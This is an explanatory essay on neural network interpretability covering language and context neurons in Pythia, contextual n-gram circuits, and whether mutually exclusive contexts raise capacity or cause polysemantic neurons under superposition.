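They used proceedings of the European Parliament to find neurons for languages, GitHub files for programming languages, and the labelled parts of the Pile for document types. The neurons they found are mostly in middle layers and include one for French, one for Go code, and one for US patents. They give 21 further examples.

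Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but neuron 3108 in layer 6 of Pythia 1B activates on it only in Go code. A later layer could use this activation to distinguish Go's "return" from the same keyword in other languages.

To see whether the neurons matter, Gurnee and colleagues ablated them one at a time, setting each neuron's activation to zero for every token. The loss rose in the neuron's own context and hardly changed in others. Ablating one neuron raised the loss on French by 8% on average in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model.

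The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and it may represent French with several of them, so that losing one does little damage. If later layers needed this neuron to interpret many shared neurons, we would expect a larger effect. The 8% increase in the smaller model shows that the neuron matters, but not why. It might help later layers interpret other neurons, or only make French words more likely.

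Gurnee and colleagues say that the neurons appear to be monosemantic but that this is extremely difficult to prove. Proof would require defining exactly what counts as French and then checking the neuron on billions of tokens. A second feature could be too rare to show up in random samples or per-token averages. To find it, researchers would have to look through the neuron's strongest activations in text that should contain little French.

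They also give a reason to expect such hidden features. Even an important, common feature probably has rare features that seldom occur with it, and these could share its neuron. For example, the French neuron might also respond to some unusual string in Go code. If so, any later neuron that used it as a context signal would respond to that string as if it were French text.

### Contexts in larger models

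In larger models, context signals are often more complicated than one neuron per language. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) found many language-specific neurons spread throughout a model, but no single neuron that controlled the output language. Some of the language-specific neurons seem to handle only part of a language, such as Arabic grammatical forms in religious or formal text.

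*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 93.3% of the neurons associated with Chinese in Llama-3.1-8B are also associated with one or two other languages. The largest group, 57.6% of the Chinese neurons, is associated with both Chinese and Japanese. A neuron in this group could help a later layer distinguish Chinese from French, but the layer would need another signal to distinguish Chinese from Japanese.

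A neuron can also prefer one language without being necessary for processing it. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a study by Le and Li (2026) that intervened on neurons selected with LAPE, the entropy method for finding language neurons. The neurons' causal effects scored near zero on a measure of language specificity.

It is less clear which layers first carry the language signal. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found few language neurons in the early layers of Llama-3.1 and clear peaks in later layers. The neurons for German, Dutch and other Germanic languages were concentrated around layers 24 to 26. If language information first appeared there, it would come too late for most of the model's layers to use it in interpreting shared neurons.

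However, language information seems to be available much earlier. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) split the MLP layers of several small models into features and traced how those features affect each other. They found that language-specific features in the last layers get language identity from early-layer features and the token embeddings. Language identity therefore stays readable through the middle of the network, even though most features there are active in several languages.

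Much of this early information comes from the tokens, which help least when a word exists in several languages. The late language features are often inactive near the start of a passage, especially where the text could still be English, French or German. A neuron shared between those languages would also be hardest to interpret there.

### Why contexts can have their own neurons while other features share

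A model can have a dedicated neuron for French while the features found inside French text share neurons heavily. The feature for French stays active for most of a French passage, so it would constantly overlap with any feature that shared its neuron and also occurred in French. A feature for a particular French phrase is active at only a few tokens, so it rarely interferes with other features.

A mistake about context also does more damage than a mistake about one phrase, because a network that mistakes French for German may misread every neuron that depends on the distinction. This makes it worthwhile to represent the context reliably. In the thought experiment, one neuron for Python and one for romance would be enough to interpret all 100 shared neurons, though the number of features a network can gain this way also depends on other factors.

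Gurnee and colleagues searched for the neurons that best separated one context from the others, so we can infer little about the rest of the layer from the few dedicated context neurons they found. Pythia 70M has more than 12,000 neurons, and most of them could be polysemantic even if every context neuron in the study were perfectly monosemantic.

### The German neuron in Pythia 70M

One of these context neurons affects how later layers recognise phrases. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied neuron 669 in layer 3 of Pythia 70M, which activates on German text. They could separate German from English in European Parliament proceedings with an F1 of 0.97 using only a threshold on this neuron.

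Fixing the neuron's activation at its average value on English text gave later layers roughly the signal they would get if the text were English. This ablation raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

Part of that increase could come from the neuron's direct effect on the output. Its output weights raise the logits of common German tokens and leave those of common English tokens almost unchanged. A general boost like this would make a wrong reading harmless even if later layers didn't combine the neuron's activation with anything else. The rest of the effect is indirect, through later layers that use the neuron's output.

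To separate the German neuron's direct and indirect effects, Quirke and colleagues first ran the model normally and saved the activations of all the later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated but the later layers held at their saved values, which left only the direct effect. To isolate the indirect effect, they kept the neuron intact and gave the later layers the values they had taken when it was ablated. Both effects were large on German text in general.

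The indirect effect dominated for a set of 189 German trigrams (sequences of three tokens). Layers 4 and 5, the only ones after the German neuron, help predict how these sequences continue, but only when that neuron is active. In the trained model, ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these trigrams. Quirke and colleagues call this circuit a contextual n-gram. The computation has much the same form as ReLU(s + c − 1), where s is the evidence for the phrase and c is the German neuron.

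Quirke and colleagues found these trigrams by searching for tokens that the intact model predicted well and where ablating the German neuron did a lot of indirect damage. They then tested each trigram after 20 common German tokens in random order, to check that the three tokens were enough without a meaningful passage before them. Because they selected trigrams that depend on the neuron, their results show that contextual n-grams exist, but not what share of German phrases work this way.

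The order in which the parts formed is unexpected. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, called checkpoints, which Quirke and colleagues used to follow the circuit:

| Point in training | German neuron | Trigrams |
|---|---|---|
| around checkpoint 10 | begins to separate German from English | the model learns to predict almost all of them |
| checkpoint 20 | ablation raises the loss on German by 0.4% | ablation has a negligible effect |
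| checkpoint 30 | F1 reaches 0.97 | dependence on the neuron starts to become noticeable |
| checkpoint 100 | ablation raises the loss on German by over 10% | predictions depend heavily on the neuron |

The model could predict the trigrams before it used the German neuron for this, and its predictions improved only slightly as it came to depend on the neuron. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit because training gradually joined two parts that already worked separately. Both parts formed while the model was learning most of its general abilities, which coincided with a planned increase in the learning rate, so their simultaneous appearance may reflect the training schedule.

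Many other German neurons appeared around the same time. At some point in training, 229 neurons detected German with an F1 of at least 0.85, but most lost this ability between checkpoints 10 and 15. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss, so a neuron's ability to separate two languages well is not enough to show that the model uses it as a context signal.

Connecting the trigrams to the German neuron barely improves their prediction. Quirke and colleagues speculate that training connects them anyway because this reduces interference. If the network stores many phrases in superposition, unrelated text can partly activate the detector for a German phrase. Requiring the German neuron to be active as well would prevent this outside German text, so the benefit would mostly appear in other languages. They did not test this explanation.

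The circuit also differs from the thought experiment, in which a shared neuron fires in both contexts and a later layer determines what it means. In the circuit, context acts earlier, because the German signal helps determine whether the phrase-detecting neurons respond. Those neurons might also serve unrelated English phrases, since Quirke and colleagues say that the trigrams do not correspond to individual neurons. However, the researchers did not look for a neuron that has one meaning in German and another in English.

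### Language and format signals in recent circuit studies

To test the thought experiment directly, researchers could find a neuron that responds to one feature in Korean and an unrelated one in HTTP requests. They could then hold its activation fixed, swap the context signal, and check whether later layers switched from processing it as the first feature to processing it as the second. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published such a test, but several recent studies have examined components that work in more than one context.

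Harrasse and colleagues swapped language signals in this way, though for concepts that the languages shared rather than for unrelated features. Given an unfinished sentence about the four seasons, for example, their models used similar middle-layer features in English, French and German. A few features in the last layers then helped select the language of the answer. Some of these were active on more than half of all tokens in their language. When the researchers turned off the late features for one language and added those for another, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

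This shows that a language signal can determine what a model does with shared features. But the shared features represent the same meaning in each language, so the signal only has to select a word for a known concept, not determine which of two unrelated concepts is present. The study also used features from a transcoder, a second network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs, so it doesn't show whether single neurons work the same way.

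Studies of grammar have found a similar mixture of shared and language-specific parts. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) found partly shared circuits for subject-verb agreement across 29 languages, with more sharing between languages that mark agreement in similar ways. *The Same but Different* found that English and Chinese use the same circuit for the same grammatical process, with extra attention heads and MLP layers for word endings that only one of the languages needs. These extra parts add a step in one language rather than change the meaning of a shared neuron.

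A component can also be shared while the signals passing through it differ. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) studied sentences that name two people, where the model has to work out which one receives something. The model reused components and some of the signals between them across English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but other signals were specific to a language. Recording only which components were active would have missed this difference.

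The format of a prompt can also act as a context signal. Work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, published in Anthropic's online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, compared how the model handles an unfamiliar name in two prompt formats. When the prompt was an unfinished sentence about the sport that "Michael Batkin" plays, the model completed it with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it could not find a record of him.

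Features that respond broadly to the chat format activate a group of "can't answer" features by default. In the chat, other features still pushed the model towards naming a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features for familiar people and topics normally switch the "can't answer" features off. When the researchers artificially activated these familiarity features, the model named a seemingly random sport. The researchers had to make changes that were large compared with the features' normal activations, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

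The small transformer of Turner and colleagues contains a simpler case, in which context determines the meaning of an ambiguous token. One feature activates on newlines within repeated declarations in code, such as lists of class members in Java. A newline can also end a paragraph of prose, so attention adds evidence about the context from earlier tokens such as "public". Spaces in the code receive about as much of this evidence, but space tokens have strongly negative weights to the feature, so the feature responds to them weakly or not at all. The feature requires both the right token and the right context, as in ReLU(s + c − 1), although the ambiguous input here is a token instead of a shared neuron.

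## Does exclusivity raise capacity beyond what independent features allow?

If later layers can tell Python code from romance novels, one neuron can represent a feature from each. With ten mutually exclusive contexts, a layer can hold ten times as many features by one comparison, but that figure is far too high for others, because a network can pack sparse features tightly without relying on exclusivity. Shi and colleagues list seven different quantities called "capacity", so it helps to distinguish how wide a layer must be, how many errors its features cause each other, and how many bits its weights must hold.

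### Ten contexts and a thousand neurons

In an invented example, every token belongs to exactly one of ten equally common contexts. Each context has its own 1,000 features, and each feature is active at 1% of the tokens within its context, independently of the others. There are therefore 10,000 features in total, each active at 0.1% of all tokens, and about ten are active at a typical token. The layer has 1,000 neurons, and each neuron serves ten features.

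A collision occurs when two features of the same neuron are active at the same token. Each neuron has 45 pairs of features, so the layer has 45,000. If all the features were independent, with the same overall rate of 0.1%, each pair would collide at one token in a million, and the layer would average 45,000 × 0.000001 = 0.045 collisions per token.

Suppose instead that the contexts are exclusive but the network assigns features to neurons at random. About one pair in ten then comes from the same context. Each of these pairs collides on 0.1 × 0.01² of all tokens, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the rate for independent features. The other pairs never collide. The two effects cancel, and the total is again 0.045.

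The cancellation occurs because random assignment gives every pair of features the same chance of sharing a neuron. The expected number of collisions therefore depends only on how many pairs are active at once, which averages about 50 per token with or without contexts.

The result changes if features are assigned to neurons according to their context. A neuron with one feature from each context never has a collision, while a neuron whose ten features all come from one context has ten times as many collisions as before. The table gives the collisions per token for the whole layer, both for these features and for features active at 20% of the tokens in their context.

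| Features and assignment | Active at 1% of their context | Active at 20% of their context |
|---|---|---|
| independent features | 0.045 | 18 |
| exclusive contexts, random assignment | 0.045 | 18 |
| exclusive contexts, ten features from one context | 0.45 | 180 |
| exclusive contexts, one feature from each | 0 | 0 |

Exclusivity therefore reduces collisions only if training assigns features to neurons in a way that takes advantage of it. If features were assigned at random, the probability that a neuron's ten features all came from different contexts would be 10!/10¹⁰, or about 0.04%, so we would expect fewer than one such neuron in the layer.

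The gain is also small when the features are rare. In the 1% column, about 0.9% of active features collide with another under random assignment. In the 20% column, about 200 features are active at once, and 17% of them collide. Context matters most for features that are common within it, such as "this token is inside a function call" in code, and much less for rare ones such as a particular phrase.

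Besides causing collisions, random assignment makes about 61% of features share their neuron with at least one other feature from their own context, and the context signal cannot separate those features. Independent features have no context signal, so a network would have to spread each one over several neurons, as Pythia seems to do for "social security". Putting ten independent features on one neuron, with no other way to tell them apart, is therefore not a realistic alternative.

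Mixed text reduces the advantage. Suppose one token in a hundred belongs to two contexts at once. In the 1% case, about 20 neurons are on at such a token. Because both context signals are also on, later layers would read two features from each neuron, and about 20 of the 40 readings would be false. Averaged over all text, that is 0.2 false features per token, more than the 0.045 collisions the arrangement avoids. In the 20% case, the average is 3.2 false features, well below the 18 collisions it avoids. False features and collisions are different kinds of error, but the comparison suggests that nearly exclusive contexts may not be exclusive enough to help rare features.

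### What the gain is compared with

A layer with a separate neuron for every feature needs 10,000 neurons. A layer that shares each neuron across the ten contexts needs 1,000, plus perhaps ten for the context signals, so sharing cuts the number of neurons almost tenfold. But using one neuron per feature is wasteful when only ten of the 10,000 neurons are on at a time.

At the other extreme is a code that uses as few bits as possible. There are about 2.7 × 10³³ ways to choose ten active features out of 10,000, so specifying the ten takes about 111 bits. If all ten come from one of ten contexts, specifying the context takes 3.3 bits and choosing ten of its 1,000 features takes 77.8, for a total of about 81 bits. Exclusivity therefore saves 30 bits, or 27%, which is far less than a tenfold reduction. The saving comes from specifying the context once instead of ten times.

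The saving grows when more features are active. For 200 active features, the code needs about 1,409 bits without contexts and 720 with them. A thousand on-off neurons can hold at most 1,000 bits, so in this case the layer can record the active features exactly only with exclusive contexts. Complete exclusivity among rare features saves little by the same measure. If exactly one of 10,000 features is active at every token, identifying it takes 13.3 bits, while recording 10,000 independent features with the same rates takes about 14.7. The circle construction fits all 10,000 exclusive features into two dimensions by using very precise numbers, but the amount of information hardly changes.

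A network could not easily use a code that assigns a number to each possible combination of active features. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyse a more plausible code in *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition*. Each of m features gets a random direction in d dimensions, with coordinates drawn from a normal distribution. As in the toy models, the stored vector is the sum of the directions of the k active features, and a unit reads a feature with a dot product and a threshold.

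Without interference, the dot product would be about 1 for an active feature and 0 for an inactive one. The other active features add random noise of size √(k/d). Among m − k inactive features, the largest noise is about √(2 ln(m − k)) times that size, and among k active features, the most negative is about √(2 ln k) times that size. A single threshold can separate active from inactive features only if these two extremes together come to less than 1, which gives

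d > k (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²

The formula is exact only in the limit of large k, so it is a rough guide for k = 10. With m = 10,000, it gives about 414 dimensions without requiring exclusivity. That is less than half the width of the layer with 1,000 shared neurons.

Li and colleagues assume that every set of k features is equally likely to be active, but their formula doesn't depend on this. The directions are drawn independently from the same distribution, so on average any set of ten features is as easy to read as any other. The required width would be the same if the ten active features always came from a single context. Exclusive contexts therefore don't raise capacity when directions are random, just as they don't when features are assigned to neurons at random.

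To benefit from exclusivity, the network has to reuse directions across contexts. It could give the first feature of every context the same direction, the second feature of every context another, and so on. Within a context, the reader then has to distinguish 1,000 features instead of 10,000. The formula gives about 343 dimensions for this, plus a few more for the context signal.

| Comparison | Without contexts | With contexts | Gain |
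|---|---|---|---|
| one neuron per feature | 10,000 neurons | 1,010 neurons | 9.9 times |
| random directions | about 414 dimensions | about 343 dimensions | 1.2 times |
| shortest code | 111 bits | 81 bits | 1.4 times |

The gain for random directions looks much larger if we hold the width constant and count features instead. A layer with 414 dimensions can hold 10,000 features without contexts, or 100,000 if it reuses the same 10,000 directions in ten contexts. This tenfold gain saves little width, because the width needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features. A layer without contexts could hold 100,000 features with about 482 dimensions, which is only 16% more.

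The number of features active at the same time matters much more, and exclusivity does not change that number in this example. Shi and colleagues report the same pattern for other ways of reading features. If a single linear map must recover every combination, the width has to grow nearly as the square of the number of active features. With sparse optimisation, which searches for the simplest combination that fits, the width can grow in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

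Even the number of dimensions means little without a limit on precision. Li and colleagues describe a code with only 2k dimensions, or 20 for ten active features. It stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero at the numbers of the active features:

p(y) = (y − l₁)² (y − l₂)² … (y − l_k)²

where l₁ to l_k are the numbers of the active features. The value p(i) is a weighted sum of the coefficients, so a unit can compute it directly. It is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if not. Similarly, p(i) + p(j) is 0 only if both features are active. For 10,000 features, though, the coefficients can reach about 10⁸⁰, and the unit would have to detect a difference of 1 between sums of such numbers. No real network could do that.

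### Computing with features that are in superposition

The usual test case for computing new features from stored ones is the logical AND of two features, as in detecting "social" followed by "security". The 10,000 features in the example form about 50 million pairs. If two features never occur in the same context, their AND is always 0 and the network can ignore it. That leaves ten groups of 499,500 pairs, or about 5 million in total. Exclusivity therefore reduces the number of ANDs to compute by about 90%, even without sharing neurons. A separate question is whether it also makes the remaining ANDs easier to compute.

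The construction in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* covers the ANDs of all pairs. It connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so the neuron's output is

ReLU(number of active features in the subset − 1)

To read the AND of features A and B, one averages the neurons whose subsets contain both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1. If only A is active, a neuron outputs 0 unless its subset contains another active feature. When few features are active, most of these neurons give the right answer, so the average is close to it.

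If each of m features has its own input dimension and there is a fixed limit on how many are active, the necessary width grows only as a power of log m. If the inputs are also in superposition, one theorem in the paper gives a width that grows as the square root of m, up to logarithmic factors, while the abstract gives m to the power 2/3. The paper also proves that a linear readout can recover all the ANDs from a wide enough layer with random weights, so the weights don't need to be carefully arranged.

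The guarantee covers every input with at most a certain number of active features, regardless of which features occur together or how often. The theorem therefore applies to inputs from exclusive contexts that meet this limit, but it doesn't establish what a network could gain by using information about the contexts.

The theorem is also of little use for a network of realistic size. The proof uses a width proportional to log⁸ m / ε², where ε is the permitted error. For m = 10,000, log⁸ m is about 52 million even before dividing by ε². That is more than the number of pairs, so using one neuron per pair would take fewer neurons. The theorem describes how the width grows for very large m, and the constants could obscure any saving from ten contexts.

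Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, study a harder version, in which a network must compute a chosen list of m′ ANDs. Both the inputs and the outputs are in superposition, so that one layer can pass its results to the next. Their network needs √m′ × log m′ neurons, up to a constant factor, and a fixed number of layers.

Adler and Shavit's construction depends on how many ANDs each feature takes part in. If each feature takes part in only a few, the network assigns a random group of neurons to each AND and routes both inputs to it. If each takes part in many, the network assigns a random group to each feature instead and reads each AND from the neurons shared by its two inputs' groups. The threshold between the two methods is the fourth root of m′, which is about 47 in the ten-context example. Each feature there takes part in 999 ANDs within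 its context, so the network would assign groups to features rather than to ANDs.

Their proof covers all inputs with at most two active features and, like *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, does not assume that features are independent. More features can be active, but allowing v of them multiplies the width by a factor that grows as v × 2^v × log m. For ten active features, v × 2^v is 10,240.

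Reducing m′ from 50 million to 5 million lowers √m′ × log m′ by a factor of about 3.6. This reduction is larger than the one for random directions, but it comes entirely from computing fewer ANDs. It would be the same if the network could skip 90% of the pairs for any other reason.

Li and colleagues also calculate the width needed for ANDs, and unlike the other two works they give the constants. A unit computes the dot product of the stored vector with the sum of two features' directions. Without noise, the result is 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two features are active, so a natural threshold is 1.5. The necessary width depends on whether the threshold is fixed there or tuned, and on what counts as success. When k is very small compared with m, the results are:

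| Standard of success | Threshold of 1.5 | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|
| the expected number of errors approaches 0 | 16 k ln m | 4 k ln m |
| the probability of any error approaches 0 | 8 k ln m | 2 k ln m |

The two standards differ because errors come in bursts. A single feature with unusually large noise takes part in thousands of ANDs and can cause errors in many of them at once. Li and colleagues simulated a case with 1,024 active features and an extremely large total number of features. None of the 4,096 trials had an error, yet the expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because extremely rare trials would produce enormous numbers of them. An estimate of how much interference exclusivity removes could therefore depend on the standard used.

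Contexts help a little here, even if the directions are random. With a threshold of 1.5, the most likely error is a false alarm from a pair with one active and one inactive feature. If the network only has to compute ANDs of features in the same context, the inactive feature must come from the current context, which leaves 990 candidates instead of 9,990. By Li and colleagues' formula, this reduces the width needed in the example from about 1,660 to about 1,370 dimensions, or by 17%.

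These results are for a typical set of active features. A guarantee for every possible set of k features requires a width that grows as k² log m, because some sets contain many features whose directions happen to point towards the same pair. Exclusivity rules out most sets, but if a context has many more than k features, some of the sets within it will be nearly as bad as the worst sets overall.

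| Result | Inputs it covers | Assumption about which features occur together |
|---|---|---|
| *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* | every input with at most s active features | none |
| Adler and Shavit, construction | every input with at most two active features | none |
| Li and colleagues, main results | k active features | every set of k is equally likely |
| Li and colleagues, stronger guarantee | every input with at most k active features | none |

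None of these results assumes strictly independent features. Li and colleagues assume a fixed number of active features, which makes any two slightly anti-correlated. With ten active out of 10,000, a pair occurs together about 0.9 times as often as it would if the features were independent. Most of the results already hold for any sparse input, including exclusive ones. The open question is therefore how much better a network could do by arranging its features to fit the contexts, rather than how much exclusivity adds to results for independent features. Such an arrangement would be an example of both correlated and learned directions, which Li and colleagues list among their open questions.

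### Each context still needs its own weights

A shared neuron can represent ten features, but the network's weights must still specify how each one is used. We can use Adler and Shavit's lower bound to check whether exclusivity reduces the number of bits the weights must hold.

If a network computes the ANDs of m′ fixed pairs of features, its outputs can appear in m′! different orders. If a single architecture can produce any of these orders when we change only its weights, each order needs different weights, because we can recover the order by running the network on m′ test inputs. Each test input activates only the two features of one pair, and the output that turns on gives that pair's position. Since there are m′! orders, most of them require weights with at least log₂(m′!) bits, which grows as m′ log m′. Adler and Shavit show that the bound has the same form if the network is wrong on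 a fixed share of the test inputs, provided that share is below half.

The proof carries over unchanged when only one context occurs at a time, provided that every pair on the list lies within a single context. Each test input then has two active features from the same context, which exclusivity permits. The test runs its inputs one at a time, so features from two contexts never have to be active together. Here m′ is the number of ANDs within contexts.

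For the 5 million ANDs in the example, log₂(m′!) is about 104 million bits, while for all 50 million pairs it would be about 1.2 billion bits. The difference again comes from having fewer ANDs. Ten exclusive contexts with 499,500 ANDs each need as many bits as a single context with the same total number of ANDs.

A minimum number of bits also implies a minimum width. A layer with 1,000 neurons that uses two square matrices of 16-bit weights holds 2 × 1,000² × 16 = 32 million bits. This is less than a third of the 104 million needed, so the layer could not compute the 5 million ANDs in an arbitrary order. That would take about 1,800 neurons, although 1,000 are enough to hold the features without collisions. In general, Adler and Shavit find that a network of this type needs at least √(m′ log m′) neurons, up to a constant, to compute its outputs. Representing the outputs without computing them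 can take as few as log m′.

This is compatible with *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, where a far narrower layer computes the ANDs of all pairs, because the two results count different things. In that construction, each AND has its own readout vector, which selects the neurons to average. These vectors contain the information about which output is which, but they are not part of the layer. Counting them would make the total large again.

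The bound depends heavily on the outputs having a fixed order, which may be too strict a requirement for a trained network. Training adjusts the next layer at the same time, so that layer can adapt to any order. Adler and Shavit also prove weaker bounds for outputs in any order. In that case, a network that always computes every AND within every context has only one possible set of outputs, so the argument gives no lower bound. If the network must be able to compute any selection of half the available pairs, it needs about one bit per pair, or 5 million bits in the example, which would fit easily into the 1,000-neuron layer. The proof for this version also uses test inputs with only two active features, so exclusivity doesn't weaken it either.

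A network can use fewer bits if its contexts need the same computation. Suppose the features of all ten contexts correspond one to one, and the ANDs appear in the same order in every context. One set of 499,500 ANDs can then serve all ten, and specifying their order takes about 8.7 million bits instead of 104 million. This might apply to loops and function calls in different programming languages. But this saving comes from similarity between the contexts, so it would remain even if they often occurred together. Exclusivity lets a network reuse neurons for unrelated features, but the network can't reuse the weights for those features.

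Adler and Shavit suggest how the argument might extend to language models. In their example, training the same architecture on only English text or only Mandarin text would probably produce two very different functions. A lower bound would follow from a proof that many different training sets lead to functions that differ on a large share of inputs, but they do not attempt one. If the idea is right, a model that handles both languages needs enough weights for both, even if no token belongs to both, though anything the languages share need not be stored twice.

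## Is exclusivity a main cause of polysemanticity?

A layer gains capacity from exclusive contexts only if training assigns features from different contexts to the same neuron. Exclusivity can explain polysemantic neurons only if it affects which features share a neuron. A neuron might respond to both Korean text and HTTP requests because the two rarely occur together, or for reasons unrelated to how often they do.

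The case for exclusivity as a main cause needs four premises:

1. A layer has more useful features than neurons, so some features have to share.
2. The main cost of sharing is simultaneous interference, the error that arises when two features are active at once.
3. Many pairs of features are mutually exclusive.
4. Training finds assignments that make use of this, so exclusive features share neurons more often than other features do.

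### How well the evidence supports each premise

The evidence that features outnumber neurons comes mainly from early-layer neurons that respond to many unrelated phrases, and from dictionaries such as Bricken and colleagues', which lists 4,096 features for 512 neurons. But researchers choose a dictionary's size before training it, and a larger dictionary splits some features into several, so its size is not a count of the network's features. Shi and colleagues point out that neuron labels can't be used to count them either. Voita and colleagues also found many inactive neurons in the early layers of large models. If those neurons are spare, a shortage of neurons cannot explain why features share neurons in the same layers.

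Toy models support the premise that sharing a neuron does less harm when its two features never occur together, since a ReLU can remove the interference when only one feature is active but not when both are. Even then, sharing requires extra neurons and weights in later layers to distinguish the features.

Mutually exclusive features are easy to find among phrases and languages. It is less clear how common exclusivity is among all the features a network uses, especially those that attention brings in from the rest of the document. If exclusivity is very common, its influence is harder to detect, because features grouped into neurons at random would still be mostly exclusive.

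The claim about training is the least tested. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, training placed mutually exclusive features in opposite directions. The clearest examples of heavy sharing in language models are phrase neurons, but they cannot settle whether the claim is true, because all phrases of the same length exclude each other.

Exclusivity could also play a weaker role, by preserving sharing that began by chance. Suppose that two features happen to land on the same neuron. If they often occur together, the resulting errors push training to separate them. If they never occur together, these errors don't arise, and the neuron stays polysemantic.

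### Rare features that share without being exclusive

Two independent features can be so rare that making them mutually exclusive would change almost nothing. If each is active at one token in 10,000, they coincide about once in 100 million tokens, so there is very little training pressure for a neuron to combine mutually exclusive features instead. This objection to exclusivity as a main cause is weaker for common features and for features that overlap with many others.

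In theory, independent features can also share dimensions. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model, analyzed by Scherlis and colleagues (2022), in which sharing depends on each feature's kurtosis, the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean divided by the square of its variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. If the features' kurtosis is above 3, the best solution gives each feature of intermediate importance a fraction of a dimension, while below 3 it gives each feature a whole dimension or nothing.

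For an on-off feature that is active with probability p, the kurtosis is

1 / (p(1 − p)) − 3

This is above 3 when the feature is active on less than about 21% of inputs, and it is 98 when the feature is active on 1%. Almost every phrase or topic in a language is rarer than that, so under this model's assumptions such features could share dimensions without any exclusivity.

If rarity is the main reason for sharing, rare features should share neurons about equally often whether they are mutually exclusive or independent. Only features that occur together much more often than chance, such as "beekeeping" and "honey", should tend to use separate neurons.

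### Sharing by accident of initialization

Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* and present it as a second cause that can operate alongside a shortage of neurons.

A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a small model that has n features and m neurons, where m is at least n. It computes

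x' = ReLU(WWᵀx)

Row W_i holds the weights of feature i on the m neurons. Each training input turns on exactly one feature, and the loss is

L = Σ_i [(1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_i · W_j)² + λ‖W_i‖₁]

The first term pulls each feature's weight vector towards length 1. The second penalises positive overlap between features. The third is an L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values times a constant λ, which pushes every weight towards zero equally strongly, whatever its size.

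Training starts from random weights, and each feature's largest weight tends to win. The first term makes a weight grow in proportion to its size, while the L1 penalty shrinks large and small weights by the same amount. Leaving out constant factors, a weight grows only if its absolute value is above

λ / (1 − ‖W_i‖²)

The threshold rises as the vector approaches length 1. With λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 when the squared length is 0.9, and 0.5 when the squared length is 0.98. More weights fall below it and shrink to zero, until the feature depends on one neuron, usually the one that happened to have the largest initial weight.

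Two features have the same winning neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, each feature falsely raises the other's output, and training drives at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the false signal is negative, the output ReLU removes it, and both features keep the neuron. Half of the collisions have opposite signs, and there are about n²/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

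n²/2 × 1/m × 1/2 = n²/(4m)

Experiments with 256 features and 256 to 4,096 neurons matched this formula fairly well. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096, even though the larger layer has 16 neurons for every feature. The expected number falls to 1 at 16,384 neurons.

The model is trained with an L1 penalty on activations, which developers rarely use for language models. However, Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also lead to incidental polysemanticity. In the model, one feature makes the shared neuron positive and the other makes it negative, whereas a ReLU neuron can never be negative. *Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests that sharing can be harmless when two features never occur in the same context and the context shows which one is present.

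Each input in the experiment also contains only one feature, so the features are mutually exclusive and the loss has no term for interference between features active at the same time. In the comments on *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features occurred together often enough. One of the researchers replied that the result does depend on mutual exclusivity, but considered this assumption fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely occur together.

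The experiment therefore doesn't distinguish between accident and exclusivity as causes of polysemanticity. It is consistent with exclusivity playing a weaker role, in which features come to share a neuron by chance and exclusivity makes the sharing harmless.

When a network has fewer neurons than features, its starting weights also affect which features share a neuron. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared pairs of toy models that differed only in their starting weights, with 64 features and 8, 16 or 32 neurons. For almost every neuron, the best match in the other model had a correlation below 0.5, so the two models had combined the same features differently. A network could still tend to combine mutually exclusive features, since there could be many equally good ways to do so.

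If chance alone determines which features share a neuron, a feature should be as likely to share one with a feature that often occurs alongside it as with one that never does. If training later separates features that interfere with each other, the pairs that still share a neuron should occur together less often than pairs assigned by chance.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons without storing more features than neurons, as when a rotation moves its features away from the neuron axes.

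How often the features occur together still matters in this case. When only one feature is active, later layers can often correct for the rotation. When both are active, the nonlinearity acts on a mixture of the two, which is harder to undo. If the features almost never occur together, training pushes them less strongly toward separate neurons. Exclusive features might therefore stay mixed even in a layer with neurons to spare.

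A neuron may also respond to two quantities because the network has to combine them. For example, a network can multiply x and y by using the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

The product xy equals ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, and a ReLU layer can approximate each square with several neurons, which then respond to x + y or to x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that these neurons respond to both, and might call them polysemantic even though the layer represents only two quantities. If x and y are features that are usually zero, we expect pairs that share neurons in this way to occur together often, because the product is zero unless both are active.

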